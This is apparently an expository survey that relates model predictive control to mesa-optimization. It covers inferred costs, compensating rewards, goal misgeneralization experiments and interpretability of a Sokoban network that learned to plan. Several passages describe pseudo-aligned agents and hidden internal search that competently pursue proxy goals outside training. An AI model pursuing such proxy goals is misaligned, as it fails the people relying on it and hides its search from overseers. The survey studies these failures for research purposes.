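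Robotics researchers face the same ambiguity when they infer a cost from demonstrations so that a robot can plan with it. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, call the problem ill-posed because many costs can fit the same demonstrations. Researchers usually infer a reward and then give it to a predictive controller. This can fail, as in the running example, where an observer who assumes an unlimited horizon infers a weight of 0 from the three-step controller. If an engineer then puts that weight into an identical three-step controller, it never acts, and the state doubles at every step.

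Han and colleagues instead learn the cost while the planner is running. A second network learns to distinguish the planner's paths from the expert's, and its output becomes the cost for the next round of planning. In a simulated driving task with four demonstrations, the planner reached the goal from many more unfamiliar starting positions than a policy network trained by a similar method. Its plans covered at most 3 meters, and a learned value function scored the end of each plan. A cost learned this way suits the planner used in training, but it may differ from the cost the expert had in mind.

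Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that behavioral measures also tend not to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. Similarly, if the plant starts at 12 and no move can exceed 10, the state goes to 14 and then 18. The controller still penalizes large states as heavily, but it can't prevent them.

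They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that measurements of it show only how well a formal model fits a system. The running example supports a weaker claim. An observer who knows the controller's model, its horizon and the form of its cost can recover the weight of 1 exactly, but an observer of a trained network usually knows none of these in advance.

### A cost that makes up for the controller's limits

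By the engineer's standard, the three-step controller does slightly worse than the best possible rule, so the engineer might want to change its cost. The best rule is −1.618x, which the controller would follow if P(2) were 4.236. With a weight of q on x², P(1) is q and P(2) is q + 4q / (1 + q). Setting P(2) equal to 4.236 gives q = 1.71, so the code needs a weight of 1.71 to act optimally for a weight of 1.

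If the model is wrong, the weight q must change more. With a factor of 1.8 in the model instead of 2, the controller's rule is −1.8P(2)·x / (1 + P(2)), which equals −1.618x only if P(2) is 8.89. The weight must then satisfy q + 3.24q / (1 + q) = 8.89, so q is 6.1. The table shows the effect on the engineer's standard, which is the sum of x² + u² on the real plant. The horizon is 3 throughout.

| Factor in the model | Weight on x² in the code | Controller's rule | Total cost from x = 8 |
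|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.5x | 277 |
| 2 | 1.71 | −1.618x | 271 |
| 1.8 | 1 | −1.30x | 336 |
| 1.8 | 6.1 | −1.618x | 271 |
| 2 | 6.1 | −1.81x | 284 |

Changing this one weight can't compensate for every error. A controller whose model uses a factor of 1.5 never applies a move larger than 1.5x, however heavily its cost penalizes large states, because the model predicts that a move of 1.5x would already bring the state to zero.

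Gros and Zanon proved that a more flexible change of cost is enough even then. Their new stage cost is

(the true lowest total cost after taking move u in state x) − (the true lowest total cost from the next state that the wrong model predicts).

The terminal cost is the true value function. The stage cost subtracts the value of the predicted next state, and the search adds it back, which leaves only the true cost of the move. The controller therefore finds the best move at any horizon, even though its predictions are wrong. For the one-number plant, with a model factor of 1.5, the formula gives a stage cost of 8.41x² + 4.24xu + u² and the terminal cost is 4.24x². The cross term lowers the cost of moves that oppose the state, because planning with the model alone would make those moves too small.

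The theorem also covers plants with random disturbances, provided the true costs stay finite along the model's predictions. Gros and Zanon give an example of what can go wrong without the terminal cost. The true plant is x + u, the stage cost is x² + 2u² and the best rule is u = −0.5x. If the model uses 2x + u, the compensating cost has a weight of −5 on x². Under the best rule, the wrong model predicts that the state grows by half at every step. A stabilizing controller with an unlimited horizon then uses u = −1.33x instead.

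Calculating the new cost requires knowing how the plant really behaves, and an engineer who knew that could correct the model instead. Gros and Zanon therefore used reinforcement learning to adjust the controller from experience. They tested this on a simulated evaporator whose product concentration must stay above a minimum for quality. The adjusted controller kept the concentration higher than a conventionally tuned one, which reduced violations of the limit and lowered the cost by about 7%.

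In a smaller example where reinforcement learning could also change the model, performance improved, but the model did not converge to the true plant. When Gros and Zanon simulated the evaporator with no random disturbances and a perfect model, learning left an already good tuning almost unchanged. The method is not guaranteed to find the best settings, and from a crude starting point it had not converged after 100,000 samples.

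### Internal rewards for limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) had reached a similar conclusion in reinforcement learning. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, they argued that designers should often give limited agents rewards that differ from their own, and that the best choice of reward depends on the limitation.

Their first experiment varied planning depth. A simulated bird moved around a small grid with three corridors, and the designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. Worms appeared at the ends of the corridors, up to eight planning steps away. A bird that searched less deeply often foresaw no reward and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently tried from its current position, which made it explore systematically. In some cases, this helped as much as planning two steps deeper with the designer's reward.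 At a depth of 8 or more, the bonus didn't help, because the designer's reward already produced the best behavior.

In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far as necessary but could see a worm only when standing on it.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Random moves | 6.0 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Agent that also remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

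The bird with the designer's own goal did far worse than one that moved at random. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on trying neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating. Someone who saw these weights but didn't know about the bird's limitation might conclude that its designer didn't care much about worms.

In another experiment, the bird's model did not distinguish between two positions in a dark room. Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an internal reward that discouraged it from going where the model's predictions had been poor, and it learned to avoid the room. It ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 under the designer's reward and 90.3 for the best agent that avoided the room. The internal reward protected the search from errors in the model, much as pessimistic value estimates do in MRS.Q.

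A terminal cost can make up for some of a planner's limits but not all. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved that a changed reward can reproduce the effect of any terminal value, but that the reverse is not true. For the one-number plant, adding 4.236 × (next state² − present state²) to each stage cost works like a terminal cost of 4.236x², because the terms for the intermediate states cancel and only the first and last remain. If a short horizon is the planner's only limit, the exact terminal value corrects for it. If the planner also estimates outcomes from random samples, errors arise throughout the plan, and a reward that acts at every step can correct more of them than a terminal value can.

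*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a way to improve an agent's internal reward during its lifetime. The agent plans with the internal reward, and the designer's reward guides changes to it. The relation between the two rewards closely resembles that between a base objective and a mesa-objective, except that the designers set it up deliberately.

### Whether inner alignment means equal objectives

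If inner alignment requires the base objective and the mesa-objective to be the same function, the controller with a weight of 1 is aligned and the one with a weight of 1.71 is not. But the second controller performs better on the base objective. The difference is small here, larger when the model is wrong, and enormous for the bird that couldn't see its worms. Equal objectives are therefore not necessary for good performance. They are not sufficient either, because the two-step controller also uses a weight of 1 but holds the state at 8 forever.

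An advocate of equality could reply that the two-step controller has the right goal and merely plans badly, whereas a compensating cost depends on the defect it corrects. If an engineer corrects the model from 1.8 to 2 but leaves the weight at 6.1, the total cost rises from 271 to 284. With a weight of 1, the corrected controller would have achieved 277. Equality becomes the better choice once the limits disappear. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate internal reward.

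Hubinger and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem, which they call suboptimality alignment. They imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop. The robot and the controller both behave well because one error offsets another, and improving the model corrects only one of them. The controller still brings the state to zero afterwards because its cost penalizes the same things as the engineer's standard, only in different proportions.

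Requiring the two functions to be equal therefore seems too strict a test of alignment for a limited planner. A more useful test would be how well the system performs on the base objective across the situations it will meet, including those in which its own model or search has improved. The weight of 6.1 passes this test tolerably, but the cleaning robot fails it.

Limits on computation may also explain why training would produce an objective that differs from the training goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system that cares directly about useful proxies does not have to work out why they are useful. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Feeling pain takes much less computation. They expect this pressure toward proxies to grow with the complexity of the environment.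 If the environment then changes, pursuing the proxies could stop serving the training goal.

### Goals that come apart outside training

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the harmful kind of mismatch with an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The base objective rewards reaching a door, but an agent that seeks red things earns the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, it will navigate skillfully to the wrong place. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it.

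A controller can have the same defect. Suppose operators can send it a target, and the target is 0 in every test. A cost that penalizes distance from the target and a cost that penalizes distance from 0 then produce identical behavior. If the operators change the target to 4, the controller with the second cost still brings the plant to 0. The controller with the reversed model did the same when its target moved to 4, so an engineer couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the cost or the model was wrong.

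The remedy depends on whether the model or the reward is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates failures of capability, in which a system acts incompetently in new situations, from failures of the goal, in which it competently pursues the wrong thing. A better model should reduce failures of capability. But if a planner's reward is systematically biased, a better model could make matters worse by helping the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently.

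In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of such failures in trained agents. In the video game CoinRun, their agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Another agent, trained in a maze where cheese was always in the upper right corner, still went there after the cheese had moved. A third agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys outnumbered chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

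More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it in the tests. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

These experiments concern behavioral objectives. The agents were ordinary feedforward networks, and the results don't show that they searched or contained a mesa-objective. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location, which is a reason to doubt that such an agent has a single objective.

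In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later explained why a few unusual training levels may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy. A policy that always pursues the proxy can then come within 0.01 of the best average return. Training that stops at that accuracy may produce such a policy. The paper's theorem shows this can happen, but not how often.

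Their alternative is to minimize regret, the difference between a policy's return in a level and the best possible return there. An adversary keeps choosing levels where the regret is largest, so if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within a small margin of the lowest worst-case regret also comes within that margin of the best return on the true goal, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets later. The proof assumes that training can reach the levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward is correct in them. In grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods pursued proxies less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, but some still did.

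Training history also affects which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Most agents trained on one target and then another. Each agent was then tested in 276 settings with a choice between two objects. Brown and Young summarized each agent's preferences by giving every object a single score. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest, although training had not required consistent preferences.

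Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. If both targets had the same color, for example, the agent valued that color more and learned less about the new target's shape. Shape generally influenced the agents more than color did. In contrast, a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young could predict much of their agents' behavior from training history alone, using a simple simulation of how each feature's value changes during training. Their scores describe behavioral objectives fairly well, but they calculated them from the agents' choices, so the scores would be the same whether or not the networks contained anything like a written cost.

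## Learned systems with a predictive controller built in

In some trained systems, engineers write the loop of a predictive controller by hand, and training produces some of its parts, such as the model or the terminal value. The engineers therefore know where the search happens. How closely such a system resembles a mesa-optimizer depends on which parts are learned.

### One planning step in TD-MPC2

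*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning agent that plans with five trained networks. An encoder turns each observation into a state, represented by a list of 512 numbers. A dynamics network predicts the next state from the current one and an action. A reward network predicts the immediate reward, and a value network predicts the discounted total of rewards from then on. A policy network suggests actions. The agent looks for high rewards rather than low costs, but otherwise its planning loop is the same as in standard model predictive control.

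Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, list the planner's default settings. With those settings, one time step goes as follows:

1. Encode the present observation.
2. Sample 512 sequences of three moves. The policy network supplies 24 of them. The rest come from a bell-shaped distribution centered on the previous time step's plan, shifted forward by one step.
3. Use the dynamics network to predict the states that each sequence would lead to.
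4. Score each sequence by adding up its three predicted rewards and the predicted value of its end point, with later terms discounted.
5. Take the 64 best sequences and move the center and spread of the distribution toward them, giving more weight to higher scores.
6. Repeat the sampling, prediction, scoring and refitting until the planner has done six rounds, or eight for bodies with 20 or more controls.
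7. Apply a first move drawn from the final distribution, then start again from the next observation.

The one-number plant shows why refitting works. Suppose the plant's state is 8, and the planner samples the first moves 0, −5, −10, −15 and −20 and scores each with its best continuation. The costs are 832, 452, 272, 292 and 512. Keeping the best two moves, −10 and −15, puts the new center at −12.5, which has a cost of 257, and the next samples will fall close to the optimum of −12. The planner never calculates a slope, so this method also works where slopes are unreliable.

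The dynamics network learns to predict the encoder's output for the next observation, and the reward network learns to predict the rewards the agent received. No part of the system has to reconstruct the observation, so the 512 numbers need to encode only what helps predict rewards and later states. MuZero's internal states don't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation either.

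Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, including running, grasping objects and controlling a musculoskeletal hand, using the same settings for all of them. It did better than earlier methods in all four task collections. They also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once, and the average score rose from 16 out of 100 with a million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. A successor, Newt, extends the method to hundreds of tasks given as language instructions, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

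### Gradient search in Dream-MPC

TD-MPC2's planner runs its model 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 times for every move. Spieler and Behnke replaced it with Dream-MPC, which needs 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 runs. Dream-MPC takes five plans from the policy network and mixes in a little of the previous time step's plan. It then calculates how changing each move would affect the plan's score, shifts the moves once in the direction that raises the score, and applies the first move of the best plan. The score includes a penalty for plans on which five value networks disagree, which is another defense against the overestimated values that Chang and colleagues found.

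The first test applied the new planner to agents that had trained with the old one. The 24 tasks came from three collections, eight from each. The table gives the average scores for TD-MPC2's networks, where higher is better.

| Tasks | Policy network alone | Gradient search | Sampling search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| HumanoidBench | 224 | 379 | 761 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

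Both kinds of search improved on the policy network, but sampling did better on average in every collection. Gradient search did better when the networks came from BMPC, a version of TD-MPC2 whose policy network learns to imitate the planner. With that stronger policy, gradient search scored 725 on the Control Suite against 711 for sampling, and 0.79 on Meta-World against 0.58. Each result comes from only three training runs, and success rates on some Meta-World tasks varied very widely between runs, so the Meta-World difference is less certain than it looks.

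Dream-MPC depends heavily on where its search starts. On a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run, the full method scored 531 and the policy network alone scored 458. When Spieler and Behnke started the search from random plans instead, the score fell to 7, even with 512 plans and five rounds of improvement. Dream-MPC does search by the standard applied earlier to the one-iteration solver, since it uses the scores of candidate plans to move to better ones, but on this task it only refines a plan that was already good.

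Dream-MPC also reduced computing time by a smaller proportion than it reduced the number of model runs. On a simple swing-up task, it took about 18 milliseconds per move, compared with 21 for TD-MPC2. A graphics processor can evaluate hundreds of plans in parallel, whereas calculating gradients adds work for each plan.

### LeCun's proposal and planning toward an image

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that machines should reason deliberately much as a predictive controller plans. In his design's fast mode, a policy network responds directly to what the machine perceives. In the slow mode, the machine searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted results have a low cost, carries out the first part of the sequence and plans again. The cost has a hard-wired part designed by people, which corresponds to a controller's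 stage cost, and a trained part, the critic, which predicts future costs and corresponds to the terminal value. The fast mode can learn to imitate the slow one, as Byravan and colleagues' distilled policies did.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes the best-known robot planner in this line. The planner implements only part of the design. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting an internal representation of hidden parts of each video, not their pixels. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the representation changes when a robot arm moves. For this they used less than 62 hours of video of a human-controlled arm, without rewards or task labels.

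A person specifies the task with a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph and the present camera image, then searches for moves that bring the predicted representation as close as possible to the photograph's. This distance is the entire cost and is measured only at the plan's last state, so the planner has a terminal cost but no stage cost. The solver samples and refits like TD-MPC2's, with 800 samples in each of ten rounds, and takes 16 seconds per move.

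Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy network that imitates demonstrations and doesn't plan. The horizon in this comparison was a single step, during which the gripper could travel about 13 centimeters.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
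| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Replanning made up for some inaccuracy in the model. In one test, the correct move was 10 centimeters to one side, but the planner's cost function was lowest at about 5 centimeters. The arm still got within 4 centimeters of its target in the reaching tests, because it could follow a move that was too short with another.

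Replanning couldn't make up for the short horizon, so people did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three goal photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system used them in order for a fixed 4, 10 and 4 steps. Without the intermediate photographs, a one-step planner would gain little by moving toward an object that has to end up somewhere else.

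Later experiments confirm how much these intermediate goals contribute. In *PILOT* (2026), a planner with a two-step horizon completed none of its trials when its goal was a real photograph of the final state. The same model and horizon succeeded in 55% of trials when given a series of generated images as subgoals. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) includes a task in which a cup blocks a drawer. V-JEPA 2-AC stalled on this task, succeeding in only 3 of 20 trials. A planner that had learned from practice which subgoals it could reach moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12. Across six tasks, practice raised that planner's successes from 26 to 64 out of 120 trials, compared with 24 for V-JEPA 2-AC.

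A better model also allows longer plans. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, and gave the planner only a photograph of the final state. The largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. In a simulated task where an appliance stood between the arm and its target, small models left the arm stuck on the wrong side, and planning improved reliably with model size only after the models were trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two.

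All but one of these planners measure cost as a distance that people chose. The exception is *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), in which training also produces the score that the search minimizes. This planner completed 85 of 100 trials on a real robot arm, while a version that used distance and a conventionally trained model completed 60. Because the models were also trained differently, the learned cost may not account for all of the improvement.

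### Training through the search

In TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2-AC, training fits the model to observed data, and the search then uses the resulting model. Other systems train their components based on the actions that the search produces.

*Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early example, which Hubinger and colleagues cite as a network designed to plan. It contains two loops of gradient descent, and the inner loop runs whenever the network chooses actions. *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019) describes the inner loop as starting with a random plan and predicting the final state in the network's internal representation. The loop then measures the squared distance between this state and the encoded image of the goal, adjusts the actions to reduce that distance, and repeats.

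The outer loop runs only in training. It compares the finished plan with an expert's actions and adjusts the encoder and the model so that the inner loop's later plans will be closer to those actions. People wrote the formula for the distance, but training determines which situations count as close together. Two camera images that look alike can end up far apart if it takes many moves to get from one to the other. Srinivas and colleagues also used the resulting distance as a reward for agents that don't plan, and found that those agents learned new tasks substantially more effectively. The planning strategies also transferred between robots with very different bodies.

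*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) applies the same idea to a standard predictive controller and learns its cost function. This requires working out how a small change in the cost function would change the chosen move, which is difficult because the solver may take many iterations to find that move. A finished solution satisfies known equations, so the method differentiates those equations instead of retracing the solver's steps.

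For the one-number plant, the calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose the controller has a horizon of 3 and a weight of q on x², and an expert who plans without a time limit always applies −1.618x. The controller applies −kx, where

k = 2P / (1 + P) and P = q + 4q / (1 + q).

At q = 1, P is 1 + 4/2 = 3, and k is 1.5. A small increase in q raises P by twice as much, because 1 + 4/(1 + q)² = 2. k rises with P at a rate of 2/(1 + P)² = 0.125, so it rises with q at a rate of 0.25. Training should therefore increase q to close the gap of 0.118. Repeated small corrections end at q = 1.71, the same weight that made up for the short horizon earlier.

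The expert's weight on x² is 1. A learned cost of this kind only has to make the search produce the right moves, so it needn't match the expert's cost.

The 2018 experiments used two simple simulated systems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The controller learned to imitate an expert from much less data than a generic neural network needed. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) places a differentiable controller at the end of a larger network. Engineers supply the vehicle's dynamics and limits, and the network produces a new cost and targets from its internal state.

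The solver can also be learned. Deep Model Predictive Optimization, a quadrotor planner by Sacks and colleagues, uses a hand-written cost and model. A standard rule proposes an update to the distribution of plans, and a network trained by reinforcement learning corrects it. A second network adjusts the starting point for the next search. On zigzag paths with sudden half-turns, the learned solver with 256 sampled plans had 27% less error than the best standard planner, which used 4,096.

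The reinforcement learning rewards good flight, not low scores for individual plans, so the learned solver need not return the plan that minimizes the written cost function. It could learn to correct for the short horizon, much as changing a weight in the cost function does. But without a penalty on control effort, it learned to exploit the simulator with aggressive commands that the real quadrotor could hardly carry out.

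### Which parts are written and which are learned

| System | Cost or reward | Model | Terminal value | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-number controller | Written | Written | None | Written |
| Deep Model Predictive Optimization | Written | Written | None | Written rule with learned corrections |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Written distance in a learned representation | Learned | The distance is the only term | Written |
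| Universal Planning Networks | Written distance in a learned representation | Learned | The distance is the only term | Written |
| TD-MPC2 | Learned from given rewards | Learned | Learned | Written, with some learned proposals |
| Dream-MPC | Learned from given rewards, with a written penalty | Learned | Learned | Written, with learned starting plans |
| Differentiable MPC | Learned from an expert's moves | Learned | No separate term | Written |

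None of these systems fully satisfies the "mesa" clause, which requires training to have found the search. Differentiable MPC comes closest on the objective, because training keeps whatever cost leads to good actions, just as a base optimizer would keep a mesa-objective. Engineers can't check that cost against correct values, as they can with the output of TD-MPC2's reward network. Deep Model Predictive Optimization comes closest on the search, but people still wrote its sampling, prediction and scoring.

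### Whether built-in search prevents hidden search

One argument for designing systems this way is that a network with a search already available has less need to develop its own. Engineers can also inspect and control a search more easily if they built it.

The argument starts from the reasons why training might favor search at all. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which training has a total optimization power of P bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend them on rules tuned to each of N different situations, or spend f(x) of them on a search that contributes x bits in every situation. The power applied to each situation is then

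(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and a 10-bit search uses 500 of it, leaving the rest for tuned rules. With 10 situations, rules alone give 100 bits per situation and the search plus the remaining rules gives 60, so training should favor rules alone. With 100 situations, training should favor including the search, because that gives 15 bits per situation and rules alone give 10.

Now suppose engineers build in the 10-bit search, so training doesn't have to supply it. With 100 situations, the system gets 20 bits in each. If training used 500 bits on a hidden search that duplicated the built-in one, the total in each situation would fall to 15. If the hidden search added another 10 bits of its own, the total would rise to 25. The argument therefore works only if the built-in search already does most of what a hidden one could do.

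TD-MPC2 performs much worse when its policy network acts without the planner, so the network hasn't absorbed the planner's abilities. This is only weak evidence that such systems need to plan at run time, because the gap may just reflect how the policy is trained. BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner, and that policy comes much closer to the planner's performance.

The blocked drawer suggests that current built-in searches leave much of a task to other parts of the system. When a planner looks only one to three steps ahead, a large network that supplies values, subgoals or costs might handle the rest by doing its own search. The network in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* could in principle plan a route internally and then give the controller a target. If it did, an engineer reading the controller's code would see the controller's search but not the network's search that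 chose the target.

A built-in planner also doesn't reduce another pressure that Hubinger and colleagues describe. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them may need to represent optimization, and it might reuse that machinery for its own choices. This pressure would apply to a planner's learned model in any environment that contains people.

A planner's effect on performance also matters, because developers will drop one that makes their system slower or less capable. In the RoboJEPA tests, a policy network that follows text instructions succeeded at pick-and-place in 53% of trials, about twice the planner's rate, although it failed at lifting. The two systems received their goals and training in different forms, so this isn't a fair comparison of planning and reacting.

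If engineers keep building search into learned systems because it improves performance, that supports the claim that search is useful, and therefore that training might produce it in networks without a built-in planner.

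## Networks that learned to plan without a built-in planner

The clearest evidence that training alone can produce a planner comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Researchers now understand much of how it chooses its moves, enough to compare it part by part with a predictive controller.

### The game and the network

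A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and open floor containing boxes and target squares, and the player must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play a box-pushing game by model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from rewards without fitting a separate model of the environment. The agent gets a reward of 10 for completing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target. It also loses a small amount for every step, which was 0.01 in this study and 0.1 in a later replication.

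The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and each of those numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a channel. To update a channel, the network combines the values on each square with those on the eight squares around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board. The most successful version has three layers and runs through them three times for every move. It has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the small version of the language model GPT-2.

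After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest of three difficulty grades. ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN that also has tree search in its architecture, solved 57%. The built-in planner evidently gave ATreeC no advantage here, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

### Thinking time

Guez and colleagues looked for three behaviors that they would expect from any planner: coping with new situations, learning from fairly little data, and doing better with more time to compute. They deliberately avoided defining planning by what happens inside a network, and asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

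To test the effect of extra computing time, researchers held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. The agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Extra time would not improve the output of a stored rule such as u = −1.5x.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) replicated the network and noticed that the agent gives itself extra time to compute. Before touching a box, it often walks in a loop back to where it started, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. When they forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. When they replaced a loop with an equally long wait, the agent followed the same path afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained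 the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, and standing still replaced much of the looping.

The extra time mostly prevents greedy mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting six steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without the wait. Completing a level gives a reward of 10, so a four-step loop that reduces the reward by 0.4 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 4 percentage points.

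This behavior suggests planning but doesn't show what the network computes while it waits. It could be analyzing the current position more thoroughly without representing any future moves.

### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. They tested all three conditions on a network of the same design.

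Bush and colleagues looked for plans using probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. Probes given only the network's numbers for that square did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predicted directions on the board, the directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

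The evidence that the network evaluates plans is more qualitative. In one specially built level, the network first planned a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. More generally, the plans became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation before the first move.

To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. By default, the agent took the short route. The edits marked squares on the short route as never used and pointed the first step toward the long route. The agent then solved 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels by the long route, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded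 in 4% to 34%.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether probes could predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead. The probes did only slightly better with access to the network's memory than with the board alone. The network stores directions by location, and this result suggests that it doesn't store an ordered list of moves, as a predictive controller does.

### How the network builds a path

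Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without probes, because individual channels hold it directly. A high value at one square of a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of paths for the boxes, the agent or both. The other 37 mostly mark objects, pick out the next move or have no clear meaning.

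Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. This lets two boxes cross the same square in different directions, because the later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one has happened.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels by erasing what groups of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the whole difference. They also edited the box and agent channels together to make the agent take a different action, which worked 88.1% of the time. Editing only the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing only the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing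 a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

The network builds a path from both ends. Kernels that read the board put high values in path channels next to boxes and targets, and plan extension kernels lengthen the path from there. Pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, so one kernel copies a high "push right" value to the next square on the right. Another works backward from the target, copying the value to the square the box would have to come from. Other kernels add turns by passing the value to a channel for a different direction. These kernels are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

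Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 9. If the path grows from both ends by one square per update, the two ends meet at square 5 after four updates. A path growing only from the box would need eight updates. The real network can extend a path by several squares per move because each of its layers adds to the path.

Walls put negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels copy both positive and negative values, so a negative value at a dead end spreads back along the path and erases it. In one large level, a path growing back from the target went straight past a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall until the other branch at the junction took over. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its plan through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change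 kept paths from being erased in 85% of the cases they tested in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes.

At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest wins. In a level with two equally good routes, the one with a slight early lead won. After Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

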